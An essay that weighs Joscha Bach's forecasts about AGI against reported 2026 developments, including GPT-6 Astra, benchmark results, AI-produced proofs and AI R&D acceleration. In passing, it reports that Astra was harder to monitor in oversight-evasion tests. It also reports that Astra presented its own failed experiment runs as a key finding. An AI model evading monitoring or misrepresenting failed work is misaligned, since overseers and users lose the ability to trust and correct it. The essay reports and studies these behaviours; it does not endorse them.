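The conference introduced Bach as a member of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. When he described the institute to Rutt in early 2023, it was still a "dream", with robotic cats among its possible projects. He told Fridman that he would rather study machine consciousness in a small system built from scratch, using principles of self-organisation, than start with a language model. His research therefore gives him a reason to look beyond language models, but it doesn't require them to fail, because he thinks a machine might match a person's abilities without being conscious in the way people are.

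Some later phrases attributed to Bach may not be his own. Lifeboat Foundation's *AGI Unbound with Joscha Bach* is a repost of an interview by the AGI Society and SingularityNET, an AI organisation that Ben Goertzel founded. According to the description, Bach contrasts today's "idiot-savant" AI with developmental intelligence, which grows in stages. The contrast fits his views, but the wording is the organisers', and the announcement gives no recording date.

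The same caution applies to a conversation between Bach and the futurist Anders Sandberg on Adam Ford's channel, Science, Technology & the Future. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted it on 24 March 2026 as *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg*, with a chapter list that includes "10 years to the singularity?" The singularity usually means a point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding, which isn't the same event as AGI. The chapter title also doesn't show who suggested ten years or whether Bach agreed, so it would be a mistake to record 2036 as his forecast.

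Bach's own statements from 2026 are mostly about what AGI is. In February he told Rutt that intelligence was the ability to make models. That year he also gave the physicist Brian Keating a fuller definition in *The Cognitive Scientist Who Says You Don't Exist*, on Into the Impossible. He said a generally intelligent system can model a problem, at least approximately, whenever its information and resources allow. His example was a squirrel trying to reach a bird feeder. If the squirrel's senses, memory and attention are sufficient to find the solution, and it does so, it is generally intelligent in this sense.

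By that definition, AGI could be a fairly modest achievement, since the standard depends on the system's resources. Bach also proposed a far harder benchmark, which was for a mind to understand how it itself works. He said that nothing prevented an AI from doing so. Any date for AGI would depend on which benchmark he meant, and the two dates could be decades apart.

Keating compared language models to the QWERTY keyboard, which became so successful that better layouts never caught on, and concluded that current models would never lead to AGI. Bach didn't address this argument. He said that current models need far too much data because they have nothing like boredom, which steers people away from material that no longer teaches them anything.

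Later Keating argued that an AI running on graphics processors could never feel what Einstein felt when he imagined falling freely, and so could not reach AGI. Bach replied, "I don't think you're wrong about this", but went on to explain that no single cell feels happy either, and that a person is a pattern of software running across trillions of cells. This gives no reason why graphics processors couldn't run such a pattern, so his apparent agreement is weak evidence that he had ruled out AGI on present hardware.

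## How his statements compare with what AI systems have done

Bach said in 2023 that AGI was not that far off, and later that he expected it to be something other than a transformer. Nobody can fully judge either claim until AGI exists, and in September 2026 two leading figures in the industry said that it did.

### Whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and thought "it might be about this model", but he left users to decide.

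Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. TechSpot noted that it was his second such announcement of the year. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang has a financial interest in the claim, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that he promised many more of Nvidia's chips in the same post. That interest doesn't make him wrong, but nobody can check the claim without a definition.

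In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the coffee test that Rutt mentioned to Bach. It also used a set of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and that nobody had yet tried Astra on several of the proposed tests.

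It also explained which model deserved credit for OpenAI's newly announced proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. That matters for Brockman's claim about Astra, but less for Bach's forecast, which was about whether such machines would exist, not which product would come first.

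ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which is based on this definition, consists of small puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also stressed that the 100% score was on the adapted setup.

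The two setups differ in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and software compresses the history when it gets long. The adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget every unwritten thought between moves, while the standard one is better for comparing companies. Still, learning small games quickly covers only part of "any skill a human can", and ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reported that ARC Prize said of the September model, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

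AI systems did much worse on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's work. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and the staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In the November round, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard expected of an employee on any task.

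"None on any task" is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had earlier removed a chart-making task because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first try. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The best average also rose from 65% in October to about 82% in November. On a separate test of paid freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best agent's success rate at 15.8%, up from 2.5% when the test began.

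In September 2026 Bach told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to consume the whole internet, or use vast computing power to answer a simple query. It would be more compact than a person and have read far less, while "learning much better than us and reasoning much better than us". This requirement puts AGI well above the human level, a far higher standard than the one he set for the squirrel he described to Keating the same year. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued that AGI arrived with the first large language models.

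The definition used so far, human-like abilities across the whole range of mental tasks, lies between these. By that definition, AGI had probably not arrived by December 2026, because the best systems still failed at routine parts of a desk job, but they were close enough for reasonable people to disagree. Mollick (2026) asked in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* whether Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and answered "almost".

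### The claims one by one

Because Brockman may be right, the table gives each claim two scores.

| Bach's claim | If AGI has not arrived | If it has |
|---|---|---|
| People must understand minds first (2015) | Open | Failed |
| 12 to 200 principles remain (2015) | Untestable | Untestable |
| AI funding will stay colossal (2015) | Held up | Held up |
| Tools will cure weak algebra (2023) | Held up | Held up |
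| Storage plus retraining will supply continual learning (2023) | Storage held up in a narrow test; retraining open | The same |
| AGI is not that far off (2023) | Open, with no deadline | Held up |
| AGI will not be a transformer (2023, 2025) | Open | Probably failed |

Bach's 2015 claim about understanding combines two ideas that have fared differently. One is that a capable machine needs internal models of its surroundings. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model, wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules, and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. These models closely resemble the kitchen robot's map in Bach's 2013 talk.

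The other idea, that people have to understand such representations before they can build the machine, looks much weaker now. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, so its own makers don't fully follow what it is doing. If training produced the symbolic models, engineers got them without a theory of them. But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that outsiders know little about how the system works, so engineers may instead have built the models in on purpose. That would better explain why Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, felt vindicated.

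Bach's claim was that human-level AI as a whole would need a theory of the mind. Machines have come a long way towards human-level AI without one, so the claim seems at best open and leaning towards failed. In its defence, models do well on clearly defined work but badly on work that needs judgement, and perhaps judgement will turn out to require such a theory.

The number of missing principles can't be scored, because people could disagree about what counts as one. Someone might count the transformer, reinforcement learning for reasoning, and retained memory as three of Bach's principles, while someone else might say that none of them is as basic as backpropagation.

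#### Money and mathematics

Bach's clearest success is his claim about funding. Axios reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, in its largest training run so far, and Musser wrote that the pursuit of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about fifteenfold over the two years. A funding collapse like the one in the 1970s would now have to happen despite that income. Bach said "permanently", which eleven years can't confirm, but his claim has held up well so far, and he made it when funding was a small fraction of today's.

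Bach proposed to fix the model's weak algebra by teaching it to use an algebra program. By late 2026 the weakness was gone. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that OpenAI's AI proved a result in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces between subatomic particles, and that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked version in November. That same week, Anthropic announced that its AI had built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the achievement was the speed and the checking.

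In the Navier–Stokes case, one model produced the proposed proof and another put it into a form that a computer could verify. The software checked the proof, while the model did the mathematics that Bach had wanted to hand over to a program. This is closer to his other proposal from 2023, in which a model produces many unusual ideas and a prover rejects the bad ones. Stricter scoring would give him half credit, since he was right that the weakness could be fixed but partly wrong about how. "Held up" seems fairer because he was answering people who wrongly thought that poor algebra revealed a permanent limit.

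#### Memory

The evidence on continual learning supports the storage half of Bach's proposal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported the effect of letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup. With the same kind of help, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% and its cost fell from about $26,000 to $19,000, presumably because it no longer had to work things out again.

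The model's own thoughts were worth keeping, as well as facts about the game. In 2023 Bach had named learning from one's own thoughts as one of two more serious gaps. But a puzzle game is short, and neither setting changes the network's parameters, so this is closer to taking good notes than to gaining a lasting skill.

The evidence does not show AI systems doing the other half, the overnight retraining. Musser still listed learning among the shortcomings of current models in September 2026. Perhaps storage will improve so much that nobody needs the retraining, and a system with perfect notes might be useful even if its skills never grew.

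#### Nearness and the transformer

Bach's early 2023 remark that AGI was "not that far off" is harder to call reckless now than it was then. If Astra is AGI, it arrived about three and a half years later, which most people would call near. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, AGI already existed when Bach spoke, so the remark was too cautious. AGI has not yet arrived by the standard Bach gave Musser, and the remark set no deadline against which to judge it. A generous assessment would credit Bach for the direction of events, but a strict one would give him no credit, because the remark would also have held up if the decade's progress had been much slower.

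His claim about the transformer was riskier. OpenAI has taken roughly the opposite view. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said in April 2026 that the debate about how far text models can go was over, and that "it is going to go to AGI". The T in GPT stands for transformer, but a brand name is weak evidence about a network whose design the company hasn't described in detail. If Astra is both AGI and a transformer, Bach's claim was wrong.

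Bach's one defence would be that he told Hsu he expected a different algorithm. A network that has gone through extensive reinforcement learning, keeps its reasoning and writes its own symbolic notation is arguably running something different from the plain text predictor of 2020. That defence is a little too convenient, because Bach was talking about what would replace the transformer, and on this reading he could hardly have been wrong. He can still fairly complain that these models need far more text than any person reads, so his supporting reason has held up better than the claim itself.

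### Whether AI can do AI research better than people

Bach's master algorithm would improve itself. Researchers can test current systems for a weaker version of that ability, doing AI research better than people. Systems that can do this would make discoveries faster, so AGI could come sooner even if it requires as many discoveries as Bach thought in 2015.

AI already outperforms human researchers on some problems with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original target. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. But public benchmarks already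 existed for all ten failures, so the agents could always measure their progress.

Designing the research is harder. In Epoch's tests, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could act on. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Rutt's 2020 challenge to Bach, to read a whole field and work out which experiments the field needs, is still a good test.

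The fullest evidence from inside a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, had staff at the company for eleven weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

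Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was 1.4 rather than about 2. The estimate describes people doing research faster with a great deal of help from AI. That falls short of AI doing the research better than they do, though this could change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

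### What has driven the gains

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that better methods, rather than more computation, have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

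Part of the explanation is that the 2020 law describes only the first stage of training, when a network learns to predict text. A second stage of reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code, and the first-stage loss doesn't measure that improvement. Kaplan's comparison included several OpenAI models, whose figures appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability index combines results from many benchmarks.

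| Model | Loss at predicting text | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but ranked third in capability. GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, but their scores on the index differed by 15.5 points.

This counts against a strict scaling view, in which more data and computation produce nearly all the progress. A looser version is still defensible, because its supporters always allowed for adjustments and can call reinforcement learning one of them. They can also point out that Kaplan still considers computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which new methods work.

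The pattern doesn't fit Bach's master algorithm either. The gains came from many improvements to one basic method, training a large network on text and then with reinforcement learning. None of them was a compact algorithm that could learn anything from little data. They look more like his 2015 list, in which progress depends on a series of separate discoveries. A master algorithm might still exist. By Bach's account, no steady trend would precede it, so years of gradual improvement are only weak evidence against it.
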